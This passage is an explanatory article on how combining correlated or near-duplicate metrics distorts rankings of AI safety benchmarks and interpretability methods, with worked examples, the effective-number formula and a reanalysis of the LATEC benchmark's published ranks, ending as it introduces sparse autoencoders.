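# Combining correlated metrics into rankings of AI safety and interpretability methods

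## How a table of scores becomes a ranking

AI safety benchmarks test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for properties like refusing harmful requests or answering truthfully. Interpretability benchmarks test the methods researchers use to explain what happens inside these models. Both kinds usually produce many scores for each model or method, which the benchmark's publishers usually combine into a single ranking. The way they combine the scores can change which model or method ranks first, especially when several scores measure nearly the same property.

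A *candidate* is whatever the benchmark ranks, such as a language model or an explanation method. A *metric* is a rule that gives each candidate a number for one property, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses. A metric's *construct* is the property its designers want it to measure. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns the table of candidates' scores into one overall ranking. The word "candidate" comes from elections. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats each metric as a voter that ranks the models, so a leaderboard becomes the result of a vote.

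### Four rules, one table

This example uses invented scores for three language models on three metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. Refusal is the percentage of harmful requests that a model declines, truthfulness is the percentage of factual questions it answers truthfully, and privacy is the percentage of attempts to extract personal data that fail.

| Candidate | Refusal | Truthfulness | Privacy |
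|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 85 | 80 |
| B | 95 | 60 | 65 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The most common rule is the *mean score*, which is the sum of each row divided by three. A gets 75.0, B 73.3 and C 70.0, so the order is A, B, C. This only makes sense if a point on one metric is worth the same as a point on another. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) notes that averaging implies that all the metrics are homogeneous, which is a strong assumption for refusals and privacy leaks.

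*Mean rank* ignores the scores and averages the positions across metrics. On refusal the order is B, C, A; on the other two metrics it is A, C, B. A's average position is therefore (3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.67, C's is 2.00 and B's is 2.33, so the final order is A, C, B. In voting theory this rule is called the Borda count. Pavão notes in *How to judge a competition* that the resulting order minimises the total distance to the metrics' own orders under Spearman's distance, a standard measure of how far apart two rankings are.

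*Mean win rate* is the share of a candidate's comparisons with other candidates, over all metrics, that it wins. Each model here has six comparisons, against two others on three metrics. A wins four (0.67), C wins three (0.50) and B wins two (0.33). Mean rank gives the same order, and the two always match when there are no ties. A candidate ranked p out of n on a metric beats n − p of the n − 1 others, so its win rate is its rank on another scale.

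*Pairwise majority* compares candidates two at a time, and the one favoured by more metrics wins. Here A beats B, A beats C, and C beats B, each by two metrics to one, so the order is again A, C, B.

All four rules put A first. They disagree about second place because only the mean score accounts for the size of B's lead over C on refusal. B leads by 25 points there and trails by 10 and 5 on the other two metrics. All four rules have defects. Pairwise majority can produce cycles, and mean rank and mean win rate depend on which other candidates are in the table. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based only on orderings avoids all such problems.

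### Two more refusal tests

Now suppose the benchmark's designers add two metrics that are near-copies of the original refusal test. The first uses reworded versions of the harmful requests, and the second uses the same requests with a different grading program. A, B and C score 62, 94 and 71 on the first and 59, 96 and 69 on the second, so both metrics rank the models in the same order as the original.

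| Rule | With three metrics | With five metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | A 75.0, B 73.3, C 70.0 | B 82.0, C 70.0, A 69.2 |
| Mean rank | A 1.67, C 2.00, B 2.33 | B 1.80, C 2.00, A 2.20 |
| Mean win rate | A 0.67, C 0.50, B 0.33 | B 0.60, C 0.50, A 0.40 |
| Pairwise majority | A, C, B | B, C, A |

Model A drops from first place to last under every rule, although no model has changed and the new tests add almost no information to the old one. It drops because refusal now has three fifths of the weight instead of one third, though nobody decided to increase it. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) describes the same effect in benchmarks made of many tasks, where near-duplicates unfairly favour the models that do well on the original.

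Real leaderboards contain such overlaps. The default OpenVLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that handle both images and text, averages eight benchmarks, including MathVista and MMStar. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 345 of MMStar's 1,500 questions come from MathVista. In engineering, *PhysicsBench* (2026) warns against averaging mean absolute error with root mean squared error. Both summarise the same prediction mistakes and move together, so the average counts those mistakes twice.

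### Measuring the overlap

To say how similar two metrics are, researchers usually compute a *rank correlation*, a number from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). There are two common versions. Spearman's rho starts from the difference d between a candidate's positions on the two metrics. Without ties, and with n candidates,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

For refusal and truthfulness in the first table, the differences are 2, −2 and 0, so their squares sum to 8 and rho is 1 − 48/24 = −1. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that both metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

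Some pairs of metrics have a rank correlation of 1 by construction. The F1 score and the Jaccard score both grade a yes-or-no classifier by comparing its correct detections with its false alarms and misses. The Jaccard score equals F/(2 − F), where F is the F1 score. This rises whenever F rises, so the two scores always rank classifiers the same way on a single test. Pavão compared the rankings that various metrics produced across 66 datasets and found that these two also gave very similar rankings there. Other pairs are strongly correlated even though no formula links them. *BenchScope* (2026) compared two general capability benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, in seven subgroups of a large public leaderboard and found a Spearman correlation between 0.88 and 0.97 in each. It also estimates the *effective dimensionality* of whole suites, which is the number of independent directions in which their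 scores vary.

A *redundant metric* is one that adds almost no information about the candidates to what the other metrics give. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (2025) measures redundancy as a metric's average rank correlation with all the others. This average can miss an exact duplicate. If a metric is identical to one other and uncorrelated with eight more, its average is only 0.11. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), which covers benchmarks for AI that acts in the physical world, also measures how well the other benchmarks together predict each one. This is closer to the definition. For example, a metric that is the sum of two unrelated ones correlates at only about 0.7 with either, but the two together predict it perfectly. According to the audit, a highly redundant benchmark can still be worth keeping to represent what the others share.

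Redundant metrics do not always change the ranking. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how models use financial tools, averages nine metrics. Six of them, with 67% of the weight, are grades given by another language model. Dropping metrics one at a time would be a weak test of the six grades' influence, because five would always remain, but *FinTrace* also tried other aggregation schemes. Kendall's tau with the published order of 13 models never fell below 0.974, so at most one of the 78 pairs of models changed places. Duplicating a metric can change the winner only when that metric disagrees with the rest. If the designers in the invented example had duplicated truthfulness, A would have won by more.

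### Pseudo-replication

Besides shifting the weights, copies make evidence look stronger than it is, a problem ecologists call pseudoreplication. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, imagines someone who wants to know whether maple leaves rot faster at a depth of 1 metre in a lake than at 10 metres. This person puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significance test on the sixteen bags may well show that the two spots differ, but it cannot show that the two depths differ, since two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. The bags are only measuring instruments, so the study needed more spots at each depth.

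*Pseudo-replication* means treating dependent measurements as if they were independent pieces of evidence. Hurlbert reviewed 176 experimental studies and found it in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics. Schank and Koehnle, in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, complain that the concept became a standard for accepting or rejecting papers with very little critical analysis. But Hurlbert located the fault in the combination of a design, an analysis and a hypothesis, not in repeated measurement itself. Three refusal tests are good replicates for estimating how often model B refuses harmful requests, but they become pseudo-replicates when someone counts them as three separate findings that B is safe.

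Statistics Done Wrong's *Pseudoreplication* suggests, among other remedies, averaging the dependent measurements first. In the invented table, averaging the three refusal tests into one score returns A to the top. This approach requires knowing which metrics to group together.

The models in a table can depend on each other, just as the metrics can. Developers often train a base model a little further for some purpose, and leaderboards list each resulting *fine-tune* as a separate entry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models that share the Llama-7B design and sorted them into six families, each descended from one base model. Dependent models cause a different problem from dependent metrics. Each model's own scores are unaffected, but any claim about the metrics looks better supported than it is. If refusal and truthfulness correlate at 0.8 across those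 21 models, and models in the same family score alike, the evidence is closer to six data points than to 21.

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, faced this problem with 4,507 leaderboard entries from 718 developer accounts. They calculated their margins of error by resampling whole accounts instead of single models. The problem is harder to fix when there are few models. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that with only 11 to 20 models, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

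### How many metrics are six metrics worth?

For dependent metrics there is a simple formula. Suppose k metrics measure the same property of one candidate. Each misses the true value by some error with variance s², and the errors of any two metrics have correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus all the covariances. That makes k variances of s² each, plus k(k − 1) covariances of r × s² each. Taking the mean divides the sum by k, and so divides its variance by k²:

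variance of the mean = (k s² + k(k − 1) r s²) / k² = s²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If the errors were independent, r would be zero and the variance would be s²/k, shrinking steadily as metrics come in. To find the number n of independent metrics that would do equally well, set s²/n equal to the expression above:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the *effective number* of metrics. With six metrics and r = 0.7, it is 6/4.5 = 1.33. Someone who treats the six as independent gets a variance 4.5 times too small and error bars less than half as wide as they should be. Adding similar metrics barely helps, because the effective number approaches 1/r, here 1.43, as k grows. If the correlations differ but the errors have equal variances, using the average correlation as r still gives the correct effective number.

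Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out the general case for sources of information whose errors depend on one another. Two recent studies applied the formula to language models that grade the output of other models ("judges"), which correspond to metrics here. In one of them, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. A simulation in which the judges had the same individual weaknesses but made errors independently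 predicted that the majority vote would be right about 94% of the time.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a weaker average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges (five models, each with two styles of prompt). This still multiplied the variance by 2.85, making the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. On repeated samples of 100 comparisons from one category, a test that counted every vote as independent found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each comparison once.

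The effective number does not measure quality. In the same study, three leading models from different companies were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges, but their majority was right on 93.3% of items. A mixed group of eleven was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges and was right on 91.5%.

### Shared truth and shared error

The r in the formula is the correlation between the metrics' *errors*. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues could compute it because they had trusted labels to compare the judges with. A typical table of safety scores has no column of true values, so it can only be used to compute the correlation between two metrics' scores across candidates. That correlation is not a substitute for r, since two metrics can agree either because both track the truth or because both make the same mistake.

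A little bookkeeping shows how much hangs on this. Write each score as the candidate's true value, plus a mistake common to all the metrics, plus noise peculiar to one metric, and let these vary independently from candidate to candidate. The common mistake might come from a grader that counts any apology as a refusal, so that polite models score too high on every refusal test. Call the three variances T, U and N. Then

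correlation across candidates = (T + U) / (T + U + N)

correlation of errors = U / (U + N)

Suppose T = 7, U = 0 and N = 3. The metrics correlate at 0.7 across candidates and their errors are uncorrelated, so the effective number of metrics is the full six. If instead T = 0, U = 7 and N = 3, the correlation across candidates is still 0.7, but the errors also correlate at 0.7. The effective number falls to 1.33, and none of the metrics measures the construct. Any other split of the seven units between T and U gives the same observed correlation, so the table alone shows only that the effective number is between 1.33 and 6. Narrowing that range takes outside information, such as a set of cases where the right answer is known.

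The two problems with copies can also occur separately. If all three refusal tests in the invented example are flawless, their agreement is a good reason to believe that B refuses more than A does. The five-metric ranking is still lopsided, because how accurately the tests measure refusal does not determine how much weight refusal should get.

In the first table, truthfulness and privacy rank the three models in the same order, a rank correlation of 1, and A's original win depended on those two metrics. The scores alone make them look as redundant as the refusal tests, but with only three models this is weak evidence, since two random orders match one time in six. The refusal tests are called copies because of how their designers made them, which the table doesn't show.

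### What people do with the order

How much these issues matter depends on what the ranking is for. Someone choosing one model to deploy mostly needs metric weights that fit the job. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) analysed LMArena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of competing chatbots, and found that the ranking varied substantially between prompt categories. Buyers can tolerate some statistical uncertainty about the top models, because if two are equally good, it matters little which one they pick. Buyers seem to use benchmarks mainly to rule models out. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people working in research, product and policy, and found that a low score could stop a deployment but a high one did not guarantee it.

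Using the same list to claim scientific progress requires an accurate error bar, because the claim is that the new method really is better than the old one. Pseudo-replication does the most harm to claims of this kind, but even a single metric can be too noisy to support them. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with 173 models on its leaderboard. Models at the top of a noisy list are there partly by luck, which they estimate added 0.9 percentage points to the leaders' score of 79.2%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. The data were not sufficient to rank the 13 models in the leading group against each other.

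A third use is informing the public, where hidden weights are hardest to undo. A buyer with the full table can reweight it, and a researcher can rerun the analysis, but a newspaper reader usually sees only the order. The five-metric version of the invented benchmark would put A last under the heading "safest models", and no reader could tell that three of the five metrics were the same test.

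## LATEC: ranking 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics

Unlike the obvious, deliberate copies in the invented benchmark, near-duplicate metrics in real benchmarks are usually accidental, and finding them requires the full table of ranks. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) includes such a table for LATEC, a benchmark that ranks interpretability methods. Readers can use it to merge the near-duplicate metrics and check which of LATEC's conclusions still hold.

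### From heat maps to ranks

A *saliency map* is a heat map that scores each pixel of an input by how much it contributed to a neural network's answer. A good map for an aerial photo of an airport might highlight the runway. The 17 methods in LATEC make these maps in different ways. Gradient methods calculate how much the answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. Occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the answer changes. GradCAM and its relatives enlarge a coarse map taken from one of the network's last layers. Three attention methods use the weights with which a Transformer combines the parts of its input. Transformers are the network design behind most language models, and they also work on images.

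Nobody knows which pixels a network really used, so there is no answer key for grading the maps. Researchers rely on indirect tests instead, and LATEC sorts its 20 metrics under three criteria:

- *Faithfulness* (11 metrics) asks whether the map matches the network's behaviour. The Deletion metric, for example, removes pixels in order of their supposed importance. If the map is right, the network's confidence should fall quickly.
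- *Robustness* (6 metrics) asks whether the map stays much the same when the input changes slightly.
- *Complexity* (3 metrics) asks whether the map is concise enough to understand, which in practice means whether it concentrates on few pixels.

Klein and colleagues ran the methods on three types of data: ordinary images, 3D medical volumes and point clouds (3D objects stored as sets of points). Each type had three datasets and three network designs, giving it nine combinations. They scored 50 inputs for every method, metric and combination, for a total of 378,000 scores.

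To turn those scores into a ranking, Klein and colleagues first normalise them and take the median over the 50 inputs in each combination. They then average these medians across the combinations to get one number per method and metric for each type of data. Next they rank the methods on each metric, from 1 to 17 (or 1 to 14 on point clouds, where they left out GradCAM and related methods). Finally they calculate the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks within each criterion. They use ranks because the raw scores have no common unit and some are extremely skewed.

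The standard deviation is useful because it distinguishes methods with the same mean rank, such as one that comes 8th on every metric and one that comes 1st on half of them and 15th on the other half. LATEC also keeps the three criteria separate, so nobody has to decide how to weigh conciseness against faithfulness.

Expected Gradients did best overall, with some qualifications. It averages gradients between the input and a sample of reference inputs, so the user doesn't have to choose a single "blank" image for comparison. Klein and colleagues report that it ranks consistently among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness, and they recommend it as a first choice. None of the 18 earlier studies they reviewed had tested it. They add that no method does well on every criterion and type of data. On images, for example, Expected Gradients comes last on all three complexity metrics. "Consistently"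 is also too strong for point clouds, where its mean rank puts it eighth of 14 on robustness and joint eighth on faithfulness.

### Testing for agreement

Before ranking the methods, Klein and colleagues checked how far the metrics within a criterion agree. They used Levene's test, which compares the spread of two sets of numbers, to check whether a method's ranks vary significantly less than they would if every metric ranked the 17 methods at random. Random ranks would have a variance of (17² − 1)/12 = 24, or a standard deviation of about 4.9. They ran the test for every method and criterion in each combination of dataset and network, and counted how often the variance was significantly lower.

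On images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for Expected Gradients and two other methods, but in only about 27% of cases for Occlusion and three others. The choice of dataset or network made little difference to how much the metrics disagreed.

This is good evidence that a study using one or two metrics could reach almost any conclusion about some methods. Occlusion, for example, ranks from 2nd to 16th across the image faithfulness metrics. But the test can overstate agreement when some metrics are near-copies, because near-copies give similar ranks whether or not those ranks are right. Suppose three of six metrics are identical and the rest are unrelated. Three of the 15 pairs then have a correlation of 1, so the average correlation is 0.2, and duplication alone lowers the expected variance of a method's ranks from 24 to 24 × (1 − 0.2) = 19.2.

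### Counting near-copies once

LATEC's robustness criterion is close to that situation. Three of its six metrics are Relative Input Stability (RIS), Relative Output Stability (ROS) and Relative Representation Stability (RRS). They compare the change in the saliency map with the change in the input, the network's output and its internal representation, respectively. The changes in input, output and representation depend on the network and the disturbance, not on the explanation method, so the three metrics rank the methods almost identically, as expected. Two more, the Local Lipschitz Estimate (LLE) and Max Sensitivity (MS), measure how much the map changes when the input changes slightly. The sixth, Continuity (CON), shifts the input step by step and tracks the map.

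Klein and colleagues noted both resemblances in an appendix and warned that choosing several metrics with similar mechanisms can bias a study, but their mean rank still counts all six equally.

The table below is this reference's own recalculation from the published ranks for images. The Spearman correlation is 0.995 between any two of RIS, ROS and RRS, and 0.94 between LLE and MS. The "four metrics" column averages RIS, ROS and RRS into a single rank before taking the mean. The "three metrics" column also averages LLE and MS into a single rank. Each method's place among the 17 is in brackets.

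| Method | LLE, MS, CON | RIS, ROS, RRS | Six metrics | Four metrics | Three metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 9, 7, 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 4.17 (1) | 5.75 (1) | 5.00 (1) |
| Vanilla Gradient | 7, 8, 9 | 3, 3, 3 | 5.50 (2) | 6.75 (4=) | 6.50 (3) |
| GradCAM | 8, 12, 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 6.50 (3=) | 6.75 (4=) | 5.67 (2) |
| Raw Attention | 10, 9, 14 | 2, 2, 2 | 6.50 (3=) | 8.75 (10) | 8.50 (8) |
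| Rollout Attention | 13, 11, 3 | 5, 5, 5 | 7.00 (5) | 8.00 (9) | 6.67 (4) |
| Guided Backprop | 2, 5, 7 | 12, 11, 11 | 8.00 (7) | 6.33 (2) | 7.28 (5) |
| LRP Attention | 12, 10, 15 | 4, 4, 4 | 8.17 (8) | 10.25 (13) | 10.00 (12) |
| Integrated Gradients | 1, 1, 13 | 11, 12, 12 | 8.33 (9) | 6.67 (3) | 8.56 (9) |

Expected Gradients stays first throughout, so the main recommendation for images doesn't change. But counting the three stability metrics as one shrinks its lead from 1.33 ranks to 0.58, and almost every other method changes rank. Guided Backprop, a gradient method that passes only positive signals back through the network, climbs from 7th to 2nd, while Raw Attention drops from joint 3rd to 10th. Merging LLE and MS as well puts GradCAM second, mainly because Continuity, on which it ranks first, then has a third of the weight instead of a sixth.

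Expected Gradients' first place also depends on including the relative stability metrics. It ranks 9th, 7th and 6th on the other three metrics, and if only those three were used, it would tie for 7th and Guided Backprop would rank first.

Merging the copies among the six robustness metrics leaves three groups: RIS, ROS and RRS; LLE and MS; and Continuity alone. On images, correlations between metrics from different groups lie between −0.26 and 0.02, so the groups give nearly unrelated rankings. Averaging all six metrics gives the groups weights of three, two and one. Equal weights would be easier to defend, but the mean of three nearly unrelated rankings is hard to interpret as a measure of one property called robustness. Someone who cares about small disturbances to the input might reasonably use one group and ignore the others.

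### Are attention methods more robust?

One of LATEC's main findings is that attention methods are more robust than the other 14, which Klein and colleagues call attribution methods. On images, this depends on counting the duplicate metrics RIS, ROS and RRS separately. With all six metrics, the three attention methods have an average mean rank of 7.2, against 9.4 for the rest. If RIS, ROS and RRS are counted as one metric, both groups average exactly 9.0. The attention methods come 2nd, 4th and 5th on each of these relative stability metrics, but between 9th and 13th on LLE and MS. With the three-metric version they have a small advantage, 8.4 against 9.1, nearly all of it due to Rollout Attention.

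A second reason for caution is that attention methods only work on Transformers, so their scores come from one network design, while the other methods' scores are averages over three. Klein and colleagues also published a ranking for Transformers alone, which makes the comparison fairer. In that ranking, Expected Gradients and Vanilla Gradient share first place for robustness on images, Raw Attention is 4th, LRP Attention is joint 7th, and Rollout Attention is tied around 10th.

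The claim is much better supported on 3D data. On point clouds, the attention methods take the first three places out of 14 when all six metrics count separately. They rank 1st, 3rd and 5th when the relative stability metrics count once, and 1st, 4th and 5th when LLE and MS are also merged. LLE and MS also place them in the top three, so two different groups of metrics support the result. Continuity is the only exception, ranking them 12th, 13th and 14th. On medical volumes, they move from 1st, 4th and 5th to 1st, 5th and 6th when the relative stability metrics count once. The results therefore support the claim that attention methods are more robust on LATEC's 3D data, but the image results don't settle the question.

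*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) adds limited support from another field. It tested 13 explanation methods on models that read documents such as receipts and forms. The two attention methods ranked first and second on robustness, well ahead of most others. But the study used only two robustness metrics, Max Sensitivity and Average Sensitivity. These differ only in whether they take the largest or the average change in the explanation, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The result also contrasts with LATEC's image results, in which Max Sensitivity ranks the attention methods 9th, 10th and 11th. Whether attention methods are robust seems to depend on the type of data as well as the metric.

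### What the significance tests assume

To test which differences between methods are real, Klein and colleagues used the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test on the same table of ranks. For the robustness metrics, the test compares one method's six ranks with another's to see whether one set tends to be lower. It assumes that the observations are independent, so RIS, ROS and RRS count as three separate findings. The paper mentions no adjustment for related metrics. This is pseudo-replication of the kind Hurlbert described.

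The effect can be large, for example when comparing Expected Gradients with LIME, a method that fits a simple model around each prediction. LIME ties for last place on image robustness. It ranks 16th on LLE, 16th on MS, 4th on CON and 17th on each relative stability metric. An exact version of the test on all six ranks (again this reference's own calculation) gives a p-value of 0.013, which most researchers would call significant. Counting the three relative stability metrics as one raises the p-value to 0.17. If LLE and MS are also merged, each method has three ranks, and the test cannot produce a p-value below 0.1.

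Expected Gradients may well be more robust than LIME, but three or four distinct metrics are too few for this test to establish it, even for the methods at opposite ends of the list. Klein and colleagues warn that the test has limited power, meaning that it misses real differences, and advise readers to look at the other results too. Their warning doesn't address duplication among the metrics, which makes the test find differences too easily.

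A better design would use datasets as the repeated observations, since the question is usually whether a method would also do better on new data. Saifullah and colleagues came closer to this by comparing methods on one metric at a time across 32 combinations of dataset and model, and they corrected for the number of comparisons. Many of the apparent differences were not significant. On one metric, nearly all the methods were statistically indistinguishable, even though their average ranks varied widely.

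Selbæk and Hammer (2026) were stricter in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They had 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, but only 13 real datasets. They averaged the results to one value per dataset before comparing methods, because treating the combinations as independent "would be pseudoreplication". SHAP, which divides each prediction among the input features, still beat a method based on average curves, with a corrected p-value of 0.019. They could not distinguish between two methods based on curves.

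The paper that states this rule doesn't follow it when reporting a correlation of 0.12 between its own metric and an older one, infidelity, with a p-value of 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A correlation that weak can have such a small p-value only with thousands of observations, and here the observations are the individual combinations, with each explanation method counted separately.

### Three complexity metrics with one blind spot

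LATEC's three complexity metrics rank explanation methods similarly. On medical volumes, the standard deviation between a method's complexity ranks averages about half a rank, compared with more than three ranks for faithfulness and robustness. On images, LRP ranks first and Expected Gradients last on all three complexity metrics. Taken at face value, these are the most trustworthy results in the benchmark.

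Klein and colleagues don't trust the results of the three complexity metrics. When they looked at the maps, GradCAM and the attention methods seemed more localised and less noisy than the others, yet the metrics rated many of these methods as more complex. This happens because all three metrics treat each pixel separately, regardless of its position. Sparseness measures how unequally importance is spread over the pixels, using the Gini index that economists use for incomes. Complexity measures the same spread with entropy. Effective Complexity counts the pixels whose importance exceeds a threshold.

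To see the consequence, imagine a picture of 100 pixels and two saliency maps. The first map highlights a solid block of 25 pixels covering a dog's face. The second highlights nine pixels scattered around the picture. Within each map, all highlighted pixels have equal weight.

| Metric | Solid block of 25 | Nine scattered pixels | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness (Gini, higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.91 | scattered |
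| Complexity (entropy, lower is better) | 3.22 | 2.20 | scattered |
| Effective Complexity (count, lower is better) | 25 | 9 | scattered |

Most people would find the block easier to understand, but every metric favours the scattered pixels. Rearranging the pixels in either map would not change any of its three scores. Adding a fourth metric of this type would increase the agreement without adding information about what people understand. Klein and colleagues suspect that the metrics worked better on the tiny images they were designed for. They recommend new metrics or a return to user studies.

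This is a shared error of the kind described earlier, and it is visible here only because the metrics' definitions reveal it.

Selbæk and Hammer found a related failure using tabular data instead of images. They deliberately damaged explanations and checked which metrics detected the damage. Complexity and sparseness gave the damaged explanation a better score than the intact one. Both metrics are calculated from the explanation alone, so they can't detect that it no longer describes the model. This is acceptable if they are only supposed to measure conciseness, but it becomes a problem when someone averages them with other metrics and calls the result explanation quality.

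### What correlation studies have found

Other researchers have measured how similarly explanation metrics rank the same methods. Their results support some of LATEC's groupings but also show that redundancy between metrics can change between settings.

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared 14 metrics on nine saliency methods and three dummy methods, such as a random map and a simple edge detector. They called two metrics potentially redundant if their Kendall's tau was above 0.9, which means the metrics put at least 95% of pairs of methods in the same order. Across all networks and datasets, tau was between 0.94 and 1.0 for Sparseness and Complexity, and between 0.88 and 1.0 for Max Sensitivity and Average Sensitivity. But no pair of faithfulness metrics was significantly correlated in every setting.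 Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate, which both compare the importance of pixels with the effect of removing them, correlated at 0.82 and 0.73 for two networks on ImageNet photos, but not significantly on CIFAR10's smaller pictures.

This fitted an older suspicion that "faithfulness" covers several different things. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) tested metrics on eight datasets and concluded that they seem to measure different underlying concepts. Their work extended a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues, which found that scores depend heavily on details such as whether removed pixels are replaced with black or random noise.

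In a 2026 study of documents, Saifullah and colleagues found strong correlations among five faithfulness metrics, including Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate. The complexity metrics were less alike than before. Sparseness and the entropy-based metric belonged to a group of three with Spearman correlations of only 0.54 to 0.66, and Effective Complexity had little or no correlation with any of them. This is possibly because the study adds up importance over whole words and image patches before scoring it, which removes much of the pixel-level detail that older studies measured. Since a pair of metrics that was redundant on photos in 2023 was not redundant on documents in 2026, a list of redundant explanation metrics would need to specify the data and the methods under comparison.

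The correlation between two metrics also depends on how researchers pool the data. Selbæk and Hammer's metric measures how closely a model's predictions can be rebuilt from the explanation. Its correlation with infidelity was 0.12 across all datasets and models at once, but 0.43 when they compared the four explanation methods within each combination of dataset, model and split, then averaged the results. The second figure is the relevant one for choosing between methods on a given problem. Calculated that way, their metric correlated moderately with two faithfulness metrics and practically not at all with Max Sensitivity, Complexity or Sparseness.

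A metric can also correlate weakly with the others because it is unreliable. Saifullah and colleagues found that two faithfulness metrics, Monotonicity and Infidelity, correlated with none of the others, and judged both unreliable. Monotonicity is either 0 or 1, and it was usually 0 because the slightest noise is enough to fail a method. Infidelity gave almost the same score to nearly every method. A filter that removed highly correlated metrics would have kept these two and discarded several that worked.

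Strong agreement among faithfulness metrics may also have a cause other than faithfulness. All five of the strongly correlated metrics in *DocXEval* remove parts of the input and replace them with neutral values. Occlusion, the best method for faithfulness, does the same, and the study uses the same replacement values for both. Klein and colleagues had described this hazard in LATEC. On images, Occlusion ranks 3rd on Region Perturbation, which removes whole regions much as Occlusion does, but 16th, 12th and 15th on three metrics that work pixel by pixel. Occlusion could still be the most faithful method for documents, and Saifullah and colleagues also preferred it when they inspected individual explanations. But agreement among five metrics that share Occlusion's mechanism doesn't rule out that the mechanism favours it.

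### Is it better to have more metrics?

Klein and colleagues make a serious case for using many metrics. Earlier studies typically used one or two per criterion, and their results conflicted. GradCAM, for instance, looked good or bad depending on the setup. With so few metrics, one unusual choice can decide the outcome, and researchers can pick the metric that favors their own method, deliberately or not. Including all the standard metrics removes much of that freedom and reduces the influence of any outlier. Publishing every rank, as LATEC does, lets others find faults that a single average would hide.

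However, adding metrics only helps if they bring new information. By the effective-number formula, metrics with strongly correlated errors add little, and they can also do harm by outweighing a better metric. Pixel Flipping, Insertion and Deletion all change an image bit by bit, which can produce images unlike anything the network saw in training, and its outputs on such images may mean little. Other researchers designed ROAD to reduce this problem, but Klein and colleagues found that its rankings correlate negatively with those of the three older metrics. A mean rank gives those three metrics together three times ROAD's weight. If ROAD is more accurate, including more of the standard metrics makes the faithfulness ranking worse.

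Collecting metrics from standard software libraries, as LATEC does, doesn't protect against this. A popular idea tends to have several versions in a library, while a new one may have only one, so the weights reflect how many variants researchers have published.

Large tables are also harder to check. In LATEC's results for medical volumes, three faithfulness metrics (Faithfulness Correlation, Faithfulness Estimate and Monotonicity Correlation) have identical ranks for all 17 methods, although their ranks differ widely on images. The ranks also closely follow the order in which the table lists the methods. Six neighbouring rows have ranks 3 to 8, and four others have ranks 13 to 16. Sorting software often produces this pattern when scores are tied or missing, so the three columns may contain no measurements.

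The published mean ranks nevertheless include all three. In those ranks, Input × Gradient is first for faithfulness on volumes, LRP Attention is second and DeepLIFT is fifth. Counting the repeated column only once moves DeepLIFT up to second and LRP Attention down to fifth. Removing the column entirely puts DeepLIFT first, Expected Gradients second and LRP Attention ninth.

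## SAEBench: ranking sparse autoencoders with noisy metrics

LATEC's table of ranks doesn't show how much each rank would change if someone ran the same metric again. A recent audit measured this variation for sparse autoencoders, another interpretability tool. The variation matters for aggregation because a noisy metric correlates weakly with every other metric, so it can seem to add new information.

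### What a sparse autoencoder does

As a language model reads text, each of its layers turns every piece into a list of numbers called an *activation*. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers. Many researchers think models store far more concepts than there are numbers in an activation, by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap.

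A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to separate the concepts again. Its encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers called *latents*, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the few that aren't. Ideally, each latent stands for one concept, such as French text. In the basic design, training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × (total size of the latents)

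where λ sets how strongly training favours using few latents. The average number of active latents is called L0. Newer designs such as BatchTopK drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. Matryoshka SAEs must also rebuild the activation from only the first few latents, then from a larger group, and so on. This pushes general concepts into the early latents and specific ones into the later ones.

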